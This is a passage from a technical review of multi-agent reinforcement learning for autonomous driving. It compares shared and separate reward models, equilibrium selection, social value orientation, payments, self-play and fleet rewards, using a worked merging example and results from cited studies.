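| Fan and colleagues | Dec-POMDP | Its own terms plus a common traffic term | Shared in the stated objective, separate in training |
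| Zhang and colleagues | Dec-POMDP | Its own reward plus the average over all cars | Separate, with a common part |
| Han and colleagues | Partially observable Markov game | A weighted sum of all cars' rewards | Shared |

**One number for all cars.** With their coefficients filled in, the reward of Bin Mohaya and Seiler is

$$r = -40\,N_{\text{coll}} + 0.5\,\bar v_{\text{road}} + 0.9\,\bar v_{\text{ramp}} - T_{\text{wait}} + N_{\text{goal}} - \sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(3\,\frac{|v_i - v_i^*|}{v_i^*} + 0.00001\,\text{fuel}_i + 0.01\,|a_i|\right).$$

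Here $N_{\text{coll}}$ counts collisions, $N_{\text{goal}}$ counts arrivals, $\bar v$ is an average speed, $T_{\text{wait}}$ is time spent below the minimum speed, $v_i^*$ is the speed car $i$ wants, and $a_i$ is its acceleration. The individual terms add up across cars, but the collision penalty doesn't depend on how many cars there are. If all 16 cars drive 10% below their desired speeds, they lose 4.8 per step. After nine steps, just under a second, they have lost more than the penalty for a crash. A crash also ends the episode, so the team loses its later speed rewards.

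Bin Mohaya and Seiler write that QMIX's structure keeps the joint action optimal even though each car chooses locally. The joint action is optimal only according to the values QMIX has learned. In the right-of-way table, "both yield" is the best choice according to VDN's fitted values, yet it earns nothing.

In the model of Shi and colleagues, each of the four cars maximises its expected return from its reward, $r_i$. They describe the reward as a penalty of 1 per step plus terms for finishing, speed and collisions. That formula has no car index, so it does not specify whether a collision between two cars lowers the rewards of the other two. The model is a Dec-POMDP if all four cars share every term, but a POSG if each car's speed counts only towards its own reward.

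Fan and colleagues state a team objective but train each car on its own reward. When one car helps its neighbour, the objective counts the whole effect on the neighbour's score, but the helping car's reward does not. The critic also receives only that car's view of the crossing. "Centralised" here means that all the cars contribute data to the same networks.

Identical cars can use the same policy network without sharing a reward, because the algorithm can evaluate each car's actions by that car's own return.

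Zhang and colleagues train one critic for each car's own return and another for the average return across all cars. With $n$ cars, adding the two gives a car's own reward a weight of $1 + 1/n$ and every other car's reward a weight of $1/n$. At their crossing with 30 cars, a car would therefore favor an action that raised its own reward by 1 even if it lowered the others' combined reward by 30.

The merging example shows that adding the average reward to each car's own reward can still remove all cooperation. When the merging car needs a gap and the lane car opens one, the merging car gains 5 and the lane car loses 2, so the average is (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. The lane car's total is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it never opens a gap. With the sum instead of the average, its total would be −2 + 3 = 1, and it would open a gap whenever it was confident enough that the merging car needed one.

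Han and colleagues call their problem a game, but they maximise one shared reward, a weighted total. A central controller collects the cars' observations and chooses every action, so their model as written has a single decision maker.

### What separate rewards change in a paper's claims

If cars have separate rewards, researchers can't claim to have found the "optimal joint policy" without saying how they weigh one car's return against another's. The hardness results and planning guarantees for Dec-POMDPs don't automatically apply, and the policy with the highest total return may fail the deviation test.

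A rising average reward is also weaker evidence, because one car's gains may offset another's losses. A study should therefore also report returns by role, such as merging cars and cars already in the lane. Researchers can approximate the deviation test by continuing to train one car while freezing the other cars' policies. If its return clearly rises, the policies weren't in equilibrium, but if it doesn't, the car may just have failed to find a better policy.

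Measured driving outcomes remain valid whatever the model is called and whether or not the cars are a team. Shi and colleagues, for example, tested how well cars coped with bad data by deliberately corrupting what they observed. Their fault-tolerant cars crashed in 12.5% of these tests, and cars trained with the standard method crashed in 22.9%. Without faults, the standard cars crashed in 11.3%.

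Improvements are hard to attribute to cooperation. At Zhang and colleagues' crossing, 88.8% of cars reached their destinations with the combined objective, compared with 72.7% when each car learned only from its own reward. But their method also adds a more elaborate critic that models how cars affect each other, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the gain came from the reward. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to change only the reward and keep the algorithm, network and traffic the same.

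## How to model drivers with separate rewards

When drivers don't share a reward, a modeller can keep eight of the Dec-POMDP's nine components and replace only the reward function. The result is a partially observable stochastic game (POSG):

$$\langle I,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; T,\; \{R_i\},\; \{\Omega_i\},\; O,\; b_0,\; h \rangle .$$

Each agent $i$ now has its own reward function $R_i(s,a)$, which can still depend on every agent's actions. In the merging example, a gap now gives the two cars separate rewards. The merging car gets 5 if there is a need and 1 if there isn't, while the lane car gets −2 either way.

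Palanisamy (2019), in *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends the partially observable stochastic game (POSG) for connected cars because their rewards are not always fully aligned or fully opposed. He adds that a POSG has no tractable solution method except in special cases, such as two-player zero-sum games. A popular method for those games, the double oracle algorithm, keeps a short list of policies for each player and repeatedly adds to each list the best reply to the other player's list. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the algorithm can take exponentially long.

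### Several equilibria with different winners

In the merging example, following the signal gives the merging car 2.30 and the lane car −1.00. Always opening gives the merging car 3.00 and the lane car −2.00, and never opening gives each car 0. None of these outcomes is better than another for both cars, so ranking them requires choosing how much each car's reward should count.

When drivers have separate rewards, modelers usually look for an equilibrium instead of a best joint policy, but a game can have many equilibria. *General Social Agents* (2025) counted the equilibria in which both players use the same strategy in about 1,500 symmetric two-player games. Fewer than a third of the games had only one such equilibrium, and one game had 10,051.

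That study uses a procedure by Harsanyi and Selten to pick one equilibrium per game, filtering the list by Pareto efficiency, symmetry and risk dominance. We can apply two of these filters to the background section's payoff table. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto filter removes the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. Risk dominance then selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the drivers' losses from deviating. If the main-road driver goes first, she would lose 4 by deviating and the ramp driver would lose 12, so the product is 48. If the ramp driver goes first, she would lose 11 and he would lose 3, so the product is 33. The rule therefore selects the equilibrium in which the main-road driver goes first.

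The rule only helps if both drivers apply it. When agents learn by trial and error, their starting points determine which outcome they reach, as *A-PSRO* (2023) notes for general-sum games. Suppose each driver in the same table gradually shifts towards whichever action currently earns more, at a speed proportional to the difference. If both start by going half the time, the main-road driver ends up going first. If she starts by going 40% of the time and the other driver starts at 50%, he ends up going first.

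Some planners avoid the choice by naming a leader, who commits to an action and lets the other driver respond. In the payoff table, the leader goes first, so both drivers would like to lead. If both cars assume they are leading, they will crash. *ALGAMES* (2019) reports a milder version of this problem in driving simulations, where this kind of planning can make the leader too aggressive or the follower too passive.

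An automated car can also try to infer which equilibrium the people around it are following. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) simulate a robot and two people who have to pass one another in an open space, where each pair could pass on either side. The robot solves the game from many starting strategies, which lead to different equilibria. It then compares the motion each equilibrium predicts with the motion it observes, updates the probability of each equilibrium with Bayes' rule, and plays its part in the most likely one.

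At the merge, suppose the ramp car thinks either car is equally likely to go first, and that the main-road driver is four times as likely to ease off if she means to yield than if she doesn't. Seeing her ease off once raises the probability that she will yield to 0.8, the threshold at which going becomes worthwhile. A second independent observation raises it to 0.94. The robot has to solve the game repeatedly while moving. Peters and colleagues also assume that the humans have already agreed among themselves, which is false when two human drivers are still negotiating.

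### What the harder worst case covers

Separate rewards don't always make planning harder. Deciding whether a POSG has a joint policy that gives every agent a positive expected return is NEXP-complete, like the corresponding problem for Dec-POMDPs. No such policy exists in the merging example, because the lane car can never get more than 0.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask a more demanding question about two teams of $k$ agents each, with a horizon equal to the length of the model's description. Does the first team have policies that give each of its members a positive expected return, whatever policies the second team uses? With at least two agents per team, this question is complete for NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$, the class of problems that the guess-and-check machine for NEXP can solve in exponential time if it can also consult an oracle that answers NP questions in one step.

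The machine guesses good policies for the first team, then needs the oracle to check that the second team has no damaging reply. For this check, the machine writes out an exponentially larger model in which each state records the whole history. A reply in that model needs only one action per observation, so it is short compared with the model, and the oracle can determine whether a damaging one exists.

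The proof that the question is this hard again uses tilings. The first team has to know a valid tiling whose last row can't be the first row of any valid tiling, while the second team tries to produce a valid tiling that starts with that row. Each team needs two members because a single agent would know every square it had to tile and could make up answers that only looked consistent.

Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, points out that the theorem leaves open the case of one agent against another. That problem is known to be in NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$, but it isn't known to be at least as hard as every other problem in the class. The theorem therefore doesn't settle how hard it is to plan for two drivers at a merge.

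Allen also considers the question unrealistic in one respect, because it allows opponents to harm themselves to harm the first team. In his "self-preserving" version, the problem is to decide whether the first team has policies that can give it a positive return, and that do so against every reply that gives the second team a positive return. This version is NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$-complete for teams of any size, including single agents.

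If the drivers don't randomise, the two versions give different answers for the background section's payoff table. The main-road driver can't guarantee herself a positive reward, because the ramp driver could crash into her if she goes and could yield if she yields. But if she always goes, he can get a positive reward only by yielding, and then she gets 4. She therefore passes the self-preserving test by always going, and he does too, for the same reason. If both always go, they crash. The test shows what a driver could get from a sensible opponent who responds to a fixed policy, but it doesn't predict what two such drivers will do.

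### Counting the other driver's reward

A modeller can make a game more cooperative by letting each driver care about the others. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, expresses this concern as an angle. *RACE-SM* (2024) traces the idea to Griesinger and colleagues, who drew people's preferences on a ring, with their own reward on one axis and other people's on the other. If driver $i$ has angle $\varphi_i$, the driver maximises

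$$U_i = \cos\varphi_i \, R_i + \sin\varphi_i \sum_{j \ne i} R_j .$$

*Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) labels angles near 0° egoistic, near 45° prosocial and near 90° altruistic. If two drivers are both at 45°, each weights its own reward and the other's by about 0.71, so both maximise 0.71 times the total. Their rewards are then identical, and the POSG is a Dec-POMDP again.

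More generally, two drivers share a reward whenever their angles add up to 90°, because the cosine of each angle then equals the sine of the other. If the first driver's angle is 30° and the second's is 60°, both give the first driver's reward a weight of 0.87 and the second's a weight of 0.5. Neither has a reason to mislead the other, but their shared reward favours the first driver.

In the merging example, drivers can cooperate at angles other than 45°. Suppose the merging driver signals only when he is in need. If the lane driver reads a signal, she expects a gap to be worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 to him. Opening one lowers her own reward by 2, so she opens if $4.6\sin\varphi > 2\cos\varphi$, which holds when her angle $\varphi$ is above 23.5°. If she reads no signal, she expects a gap to be worth 1.4 to him, so she opens only if her angle is above 55.0°.

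The merging driver also needs a reason to signal honestly. When he isn't in need, a gap adds 1 to his reward and subtracts 2 from hers, so he stays silent if his angle is above 26.6°. When he is in need, he signals if his angle is below 68.2°. The 1.30 policy is therefore an equilibrium whenever both drivers' angles are between about 26.6° and 55.0°.

Above 55°, the lane driver opens a gap even without a signal, and the total falls to 1.00. A driver who is too considerate can therefore leave the pair worse off. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise says that the best angle for traffic as a whole is between the two extremes.

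Angles in the right range don't guarantee that drivers reach the better equilibrium. They could still adopt the reverse convention, in which silence means need, or treat the signal as meaningless. If they treat it as meaningless, a gap is worth 3 to the merging car on average, so a lane driver whose angle is above 33.7° always opens a gap and one whose angle is below it never does.

With more than two cars, the effect of the angle also depends on how the modeller combines the other cars' rewards. The formula above adds them up, so cars at 45° share a reward however many there are. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) instead averages them over the adjacent vehicles. If 30 cars at 45° each averaged the other 29 cars' rewards, each would weight its own reward 29 times as heavily as any other car's.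 They would need an angle of 88° to share a reward. Readers therefore can't tell how cooperative a paper's cars are from the angle alone.

An engineer can choose an automated car's social value orientation angle but has to estimate a human driver's. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) finds that people's altruism varies too much to rely on any one value, and suggests that automated cars should accommodate human drivers. Toghi and colleagues add that a person's orientation isn't constant and that human drivers can't transmit it to other cars.

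*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) treats each driver's cooperativeness and personal goals as hidden quantities, which can be hard to tell apart. If opening a gap lowered the lane driver's reward by only 0.5 because she was in no hurry, she would follow the signal at any angle above 6.2°. An observer couldn't tell whether she was considerate or just had time to spare, and might wrongly expect the same courtesy from her during rush hour.

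Finding Nash equilibria for such drivers also requires long computations, according to *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022). The paper instead puts the weighted reward into an MDP for a single car that meets a pedestrian. This makes the car considerate, but the MDP doesn't model the pedestrian as someone who is also planning.

### Paying for the gap

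Payments change what drivers gain without requiring them to care about each other. Suppose the merging car pays the lane car $p$ whenever it signals and the lane car opens a gap. The lane car gets no payment if it opens a gap when the merging car hasn't actually signalled.

When the lane car reads a signal, the merging car has actually signalled 90% of the time. Opening therefore earns the lane car $0.9p - 2$ on average, which is positive if the price $p$ is above 2.22. When the merging car is in need, signalling earns it $0.9(5-p)$, while silence earns it 0.5 because the lane car sometimes opens by mistake, so it signals if $p$ is below 4.44. When it isn't in need, it stays silent if $p$ is above 0.89. The 1.30 policy is therefore an equilibrium for every price between about 2.22 and 4.44.

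| Price | Merging car's expected reward | Lane car's expected reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not an equilibrium) | 2.30 | −1.00 | 1.30 |
| 2.22 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| 4.44 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Within this range, changing the price only changes how the cars divide the 1.30. Having a price also fixes what the signal means. Under the reverse convention, a merging car in need would stay silent and pay nothing, so the lane car would have no reason to open a gap. But at every price there is still a bad equilibrium in which the merging car never signals and the lane car never opens a gap, because neither can gain by changing alone.

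The arrangement depends on a trustworthy record of who signalled. If the lane car were paid whenever it claimed to have read a signal, it would open every time at a price of 3 and claim the money. It would earn 1.00, the merging car would earn 0, and the total would fall back to 1.00.

Prices can also exclude drivers with little money. Suppose paying $p$ hurts one merging driver as much as paying $2p$ hurts another. The first driver's highest acceptable price is then 2.22, half the second driver's 4.44. At a price of 3, the first driver stays silent even when his lane is about to end, although the gap is worth as much to him as to the second driver.

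Road tolls apply the same idea to a whole stream of traffic. On Pigou's narrow road, a toll worth half an hour makes the two roads equally attractive when the drivers split evenly, which is the split with the lowest average travel time. For bottlenecks, the economist William Vickrey proposed a toll that varies with the time of day. *CARMA* (2022) explains that such a toll could in theory eliminate the queue, but objects that systems based on money, including those in which travellers trade road-use credits for money, favour people with high incomes.

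Other researchers have proposed auctions at crossings. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, a 2019 paper on such schemes, describes one in which an intersection manager auctions the earliest time slot to the cars at the front of each lane. Another scheme charges each of those cars according to its effect on the others. In the merging example, opening a gap lowers the lane car's reward by 2, so the merging car would be charged 2 and would have no reason to misreport how much it values the gap. But the lane car would need at least 2.22 to open a gap voluntarily, so either somebody has to pay the difference or the manager has to control who goes.

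*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019) replaces money with points called karma. Every car starts with some points, and the car that goes first gives points to the car that yields, so the total stays constant. A lane driver who opens a gap today can spend the points when she needs a gap later. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) cites a similar scheme that uses artificial currency instead of tolls to divide traffic between two roads.

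Karma removes the direct advantage of being rich, but points are useful only to drivers who expect to spend them. A tourist on the last day of a trip has no reason to earn any. *CARMA* also notes that getting people to reveal their true needs is generally hard without money, because a planner has no other incentive that works for everyone.

### Training cars against copies of themselves

Self-play searches for an equilibrium by trial and error. It avoids the need for a separate model of other drivers, because a copy of the learner drives every car:

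1. **Copy.** The trainer puts the current policy network into every car in a simulated scene.
2. **Drive.** Each car acts on its own observations and collects its own reward.
3. **Update.** The algorithm adjusts the network as in the previous section, judging each action by the return of the car that took it.
4. **Repeat.** The trainer copies the updated network into every car, so each learner now faces better drivers.

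In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) train cars this way on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Each scene has 32 road users in a 200-metre square. A car receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and a penalty of $C(1 + 0.1v)$ if it hits another vehicle at $v$ metres per second. The trainer draws $C$ at random between 0 and 1 for each car and includes it in the car's observations. With $C = 1$, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s equals the reward for eight waypoints. With $C$ near 0, there is almost no penalty, so one network learns to drive both cautiously and recklessly.

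Self-play requires a lot of driving, but simulators can now generate it quickly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

If self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium, which need not be a good one. In the merging example with separate rewards, the lane car would learn never to open a gap. Where there are several good equilibria, the trained cars may learn one that people don't use. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found this in a small traffic game with ten agents. Agents from different training runs learned to keep to different sides of the road. Each group did well on its own but worse when the researchers mixed them.

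The same thing can happen with right of way. The cars trained by Sisask and colleagues never collided in 63 tests at junctions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of them. The reward penalises crashes but includes no rule about who should wait, so any convention that all the copies follow works equally well. Discounting also makes a car arrive as early as possible, whereas most people, as Cornelisse and colleagues point out, only want to arrive on time.

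This matters much less in a zero-sum game such as chess, where each copy benefits from finding the other's weaknesses and a stranger can't exploit an equilibrium strategy. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain that partners with common interests instead learn to avoid each other's weaknesses, which therefore remain uncorrected. Rewarding one partner for making the other fail isn't a good remedy, because the rewarded partner can simply refuse to cooperate or, on a road, cause a crash. Lauffer and colleagues restrict this adversary to policies that would be a best reply to some possible partner, which rules out pointless sabotage.

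Data from human drivers can steer self-play towards human conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues first train a network $\tau$ to imitate a small sample of human driving, then train the self-play policy $\pi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_o\big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary self-play objective. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from the imitator's. Thirty minutes of human driving data was enough to cut the car's at-fault collision rate by about two thirds when it drove among recorded human traffic.

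This little data can be enough because the car doesn't have to learn to drive from it. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the people the agent will meet already follow some equilibrium, so a few observations only have to show which one. For a class of games in which the reward for following a convention rises as others follow it more closely, they prove that using observed human actions never reduces the range of starting points that lead to the human convention, and can increase it.

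But forcing the agents to keep copying those actions throughout training can create a false equilibrium. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Left alone, all five settle on the same choice. If the trainer forces one of them to choose A, the other four can still settle on B, even though the fifth would switch to B if it were free to choose. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore recommend fading out the weight on imitation if this becomes a problem.

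### One car that predicts everyone else

The remaining option is to plan for one car and treat everyone else's behaviour as part of the environment, which turns the game into an ordinary POMDP. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write that this approach needs less computation, makes training simpler, and gives the car only the information it would have on a real road, where it can't see other drivers' intentions. In *DriveZero* (2026), training only one car gave about the same average driving scores as self-play.

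The quality of the plan depends on the prediction model. The simplest models forecast a fixed path for each car, which can leave a merging car waiting for a gap that would open only if it started to move. Better models predict how other drivers react, often with a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model, and keep a belief about hidden traits such as patience or destination. Peters and colleagues regard the driver models in much of this work as highly simplified and somewhat arbitrary.

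Even an accurate model of how people react today can become wrong once the car acts on it. Suppose merging drivers currently signal only when in need, and lane drivers usually make room when they see a signal. A planner that learns from this traffic predicts that a signal produces a gap 90% of the time. It therefore has its car signal every time, which raises its predicted reward from 2.30 to 2.70.

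Now suppose the lane drivers have a social value orientation of 25°, just enough to respond to honest signals. They keep opening gaps if at most about 12% of merging cars always signal. Above that share, a signal is too weak as evidence of need, and they stop opening gaps for anyone. Both the planner's cars and the honest drivers then get 0.

A road test with a few cars would confirm the 2.70 and miss this failure, which appears only after the company has sold enough cars to change what a signal means. Valiente, Razzaghpour and colleagues (2022) say in *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* that human drivers continually update their policies in response to automated vehicles. According to Palanisamy, such adaptation violates the assumptions of single-agent learning because it changes the transition probabilities.

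Retraining the predictor on new data helps if people adapt slowly. But each new policy changes their behaviour again, and the process may not settle. In the merging example, the earlier test for a shared reward showed that the two cars can take turns changing policy, each gaining from every change it makes, and end up where they started. If the predictor is always one step behind, retraining could repeat that cycle indefinitely.

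### A team inside the fleet and a game outside it

A company with many cars on the same road doesn't have to choose one model for all of them. As noted earlier, its own cars can share a reward, while everyone else keeps a separate one. If $F$ is the set of fleet cars, the company can give all of them the reward

$$R_F = \sum_{i \in F} R_i + w \sum_{k \notin F} R_k ,$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to outsiders. As long as the outsiders' policies are fixed and known, choosing the fleet's joint policy is a Dec-POMDP, and the planning and training methods for a shared reward apply. If the outsiders respond, it becomes a game between the fleet and the rest. Two rival fleets with two or more cars each are close to the setting of Goldsmith and Mundhenk.

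Toghi and colleagues similarly divide a car's reward into its own driving performance, "cooperation" with other automated cars, and "sympathy" towards human drivers, each with an adjustable weight. To keep learning stable, they train one car at a time while the others' policies stay fixed, then copy its new policy to the others.

Their cars still don't quite form a team, because each car's reward counts only the vehicles within its perception range and gives nearby humans more weight than distant ones. Two cars in different places therefore have different rewards. To make the problem a Dec-POMDP, the fleet's trainer would have to calculate one total reward and give it to every car.

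In the merging example, two cars from the same fleet can use the signal and earn the full 1.30. If the merging driver is a self-interested outsider, his signal is useless, as in the earlier case of one selfish driver. The fleet's lane car should then always open if $w$ is above 2/3, for a total of 1.00, and never open if $w$ is lower, for a total of 0. The company may prefer a low $w$ because the benefits of a high one go to people who aren't its customers, but a road authority would want a higher $w$.

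The lane car also needs to know whether the merging car belongs to its fleet. Suppose $w$ is 0, outsiders always signal, and the lane car can't tell them from fleet members. Following the signal then earns the fleet 1.30 on average when the merging car is a fleet member and −1.80 when it isn't, so following is worthwhile only if more than about 58% of the cars on the ramp belong to the fleet. A radio message that reliably identifies fleet cars would let the lane car cooperate with them however few there are, so the modeller should include that message among the observations.

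## Driving experiments with shared, separate and mixed rewards

Few driving studies change only the reward. Some use one kind of reward and report what the cars learn, and others change the reward and the algorithm together.

Cars can do badly in these studies because their interests conflict, so that a car gains by leaving the plan that would suit the group, or because training failed to find a good policy, for instance because of the credit assignment problem. Comparing total rewards can often distinguish the two causes. No joint policy can earn a higher total than the one that maximizes it. So if training on the total reward produces a lower total than training on something else, the training has failed, and the shared goal isn't the cause.

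### Road rules that nobody programmed

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained cars to reach their destinations quickly without crashing, then checked which traffic rules they had picked up. The scenes include a four-way crossing with up to eight cars, a one-way road with ten, and junctions copied from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Car $i$'s reward at step $t$ is

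$$r_{i,t} = \mathbb{1}[\text{arrives}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{crashes}] - \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\lVert a_{i,t}-a_{i,t-1}\rVert}{a_{\max}} - \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{d_{i,t}}{d_{i,0}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $d_{i,t}$ is the car's distance from its goal. The third term penalises jerky control, and the fourth penalises taking a long time. A car that hits another or leaves the road loses 1 and takes no further part.

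Pal and colleagues call the problem a Dec-POMDP and set out to maximise the sum of the cars' expected returns. But their formula gives each car its own reward, and their learning rule, as printed, has no car index to show which car's reward it uses. The difference between shared and separate rewards may matter less here than elsewhere, because a crash lowers both cars' rewards by 1, whoever caused it, and the other terms depend mainly on a car's own driving. The rewards therefore come close to the form that passes the potential test.

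The trained cars developed several familiar traffic rules. The simulated traffic light shows one of three values with no colour attached, so Pal and colleagues had to watch the cars to find out which value meant "stop". A car alone at the crossing ignored the light. Cars obeyed it more often if they had trained in heavier traffic or if the researchers had randomly blanked out some of their laser readings to simulate poorer perception. Cars also kept to lanes more consistently with 25% or 50% of the readings missing than with none missing, but they learned poorly with 75% missing.

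Pal and colleagues found that the car that arrived first at a nuScenes junction also left first 85.25% of the time. About 98.45% of cars kept enough distance to stop safely, compared with 99.56% of the human drivers in the recordings. On the one-way road, the faster cars gathered on the right and the slower ones on the left. When each car could send one bit to the car behind, the bit became a better guide to where the sender was heading as the sensors got worse.

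So cars can learn lanes, lights and useful signals from a simple reward if the road is crowded and they can't see well. The study didn't train cars purely on their own rewards, so we can't tell whether the team objective was necessary.

### Everyone's average or the neighbours' average

Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, did change only the reward in one of their experiments. Their road is 520 metres long and has a 100-metre merging lane. In the lightest traffic, one to three automated cars share it with one to three human-driven ones. In the heaviest, there are four to six automated cars and three to five human-driven ones. Each automated car has its own score,

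$$r_i = 200\,r_c + r_s + 4\,r_h + 4\,r_m .$$

The collision term $r_c$ is −1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The speed term $r_s$ rises from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. $r_h$ is negative when the car follows less than 1.2 seconds behind another, and $r_m$ falls towards −1 as a ramp car nears the end of its lane.

The experiment compared two rewards based on these scores. The first was a shared reward, which gave every car the average score of all the automated cars. The second gave each car the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. The neighbour average led to higher scores at all three traffic levels. The shared reward did reasonably well in light and medium traffic, but its average score in evaluation was below zero in the heaviest traffic.

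Chen and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. The result supports that explanation, since their stated aim is to maximise the total and training on the total produced less of it. But six cars is a small team. In the idealised calculation from the training section, going from three cars to six raises the number of trials needed from 8 to 20, which seems too small an increase to turn success into failure.

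The choice of algorithm probably contributed. Chen and colleagues also tested three established policy-gradient algorithms, MAPPO, MAA2C and MAACKTR, with the shared reward. The table compares their collision rates with those of the neighbour-average method.

| Method | Reward | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-average method | Neighbours' average | 0% | 7% | 16% |
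| MAA2C | All automated cars' average | 2% | 8% | 52% |
| MAPPO | All automated cars' average | 0% | 2% | 34% |
| MAACKTR | All automated cars' average | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| Neighbour-average method with safety supervisor | Neighbours' average | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In heavy traffic, MAA2C crashed about three times as often as the closely related neighbour-average method. But MAACKTR, which used the same shared reward as MAA2C, had a crash rate within two points of the neighbour-average method's, although its cars drove more slowly. In medium traffic, MAPPO's cars were safer and faster than those using the neighbour average. The methods differ in more than their rewards, but the results show that some algorithms can learn from a shared reward in this scene.

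The safety supervisor made more difference than any choice of reward. It predicts each car's path eight steps ahead and replaces an action that would lead to a collision.

No car in the study trained on its own score alone, so the results don't show how selfish drivers would behave. The reward also leaves out the human drivers, as it does in the similar ramp model of Teng and colleagues.

### A shared reward that forty cars couldn't learn from

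Peng and colleagues tested individual, neighbourhood, global and mixed rewards in the same five scenes. Their method, CoPO, uses a social value orientation angle to mix each car's own reward with the average reward of all cars within a fixed radius, including the car itself, rather than with the sum of the others' rewards. It draws each car's angle from a distribution and adjusts that distribution during training to raise the total reward. The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their goals.

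| Scene | Cars at the start | Own reward | Neighbours' average | All cars' average | CoPO's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Crossing without lights | 30 | 60.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 40 | 82.9 | 57.3 | 0 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0 | 79.7 |
| Car park | 10 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 0 | 65.0 |

The experiments don't show the self-sacrifice that Peng and colleagues expect from a summed reward, because the cars trained on everyone's average reward never reached a goal and so had no success to give up. Peng and colleagues attribute this failure to credit assignment, meaning that a car can't connect its actions with the average reward of all the cars. The result fits that explanation, because a team that maximised the total reward would be unlikely to leave every car short of its goal.

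The shared reward was also unlikely to do well, because Peng and colleagues trained the agents on it with an algorithm for independent learners, without value decomposition or any other method designed to divide credit among agents. The column of zeros is therefore evidence against that combination of reward and algorithm, and doesn't show how a well-trained team would drive.

Using the neighbours' average causes a milder version of the same problem. In the car park, it cut the success rate from 61% to 6%, even though each car has a noticeable share in the average when there are only ten.

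In a preliminary test on a simplified roundabout, Peng and colleagues gave each car a random angle between 0° and 90° during training and told it the angle. They then tested the cars all at the same angle, and success peaked at an intermediate value. The decline towards 90° looks more like a learning problem than a sign that drivers can be too considerate. Drivers do become too considerate in the merging example above 55°, but in that example a car at 90° ignores its own reward. In CoPO, a car at 90° still counts itself as one of the neighbours, so if all the cars were close together, they would form a team with a shared reward. Such a team can do at least as well in total as any other group.

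### How much of the aggression is self-interest?

At the crossing without lights, cars with purely individual rewards drove straight into the middle and blocked it. This looks like a conflict of interest, because each car gains by pushing in but together they cause a jam. CoPO's cars queued and yielded, and 79% of them got through, compared with 60% of the cars with individual rewards.

Two other results from Peng and colleagues make this explanation less convincing. They tested a version of CoPO that keeps the angles in a narrow range around zero, so that each car's reward is almost entirely its own. At the crossing, 70.2% of these cars succeeded, so more than half of CoPO's improvement appeared with almost no weight on other cars' rewards. At the tollgate, only 60.5% succeeded, 22 points less than with a plain own reward. These two rewards are nearly identical, so details of the training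 must matter a great deal.

The second result comes from tests with different numbers of cars. At the roundabout and the crossing, own-reward cars did worse in thinner traffic than in the dense traffic they had trained in. Fewer cars should mean fewer conflicts, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the drop. Peng and colleagues think the cars had adapted too closely to one traffic level.

A deviation test would retrain one car while the others kept rushing. If that car gained by waiting, self-interest couldn't explain the jam. The paper doesn't report such a test.

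### A case where interests don't conflict

In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) ran a complete version of the deviation test on a two-route network like the one in their earlier study. Each day, 22 drivers choose between a shorter road, where they must give way, and a slightly longer one, where they have priority. The simulated human drivers have 200 days to learn that the shorter road is better. Ten of them then switch to automated cars, which start learning from scratch, while the other 12 stay on the shorter road.

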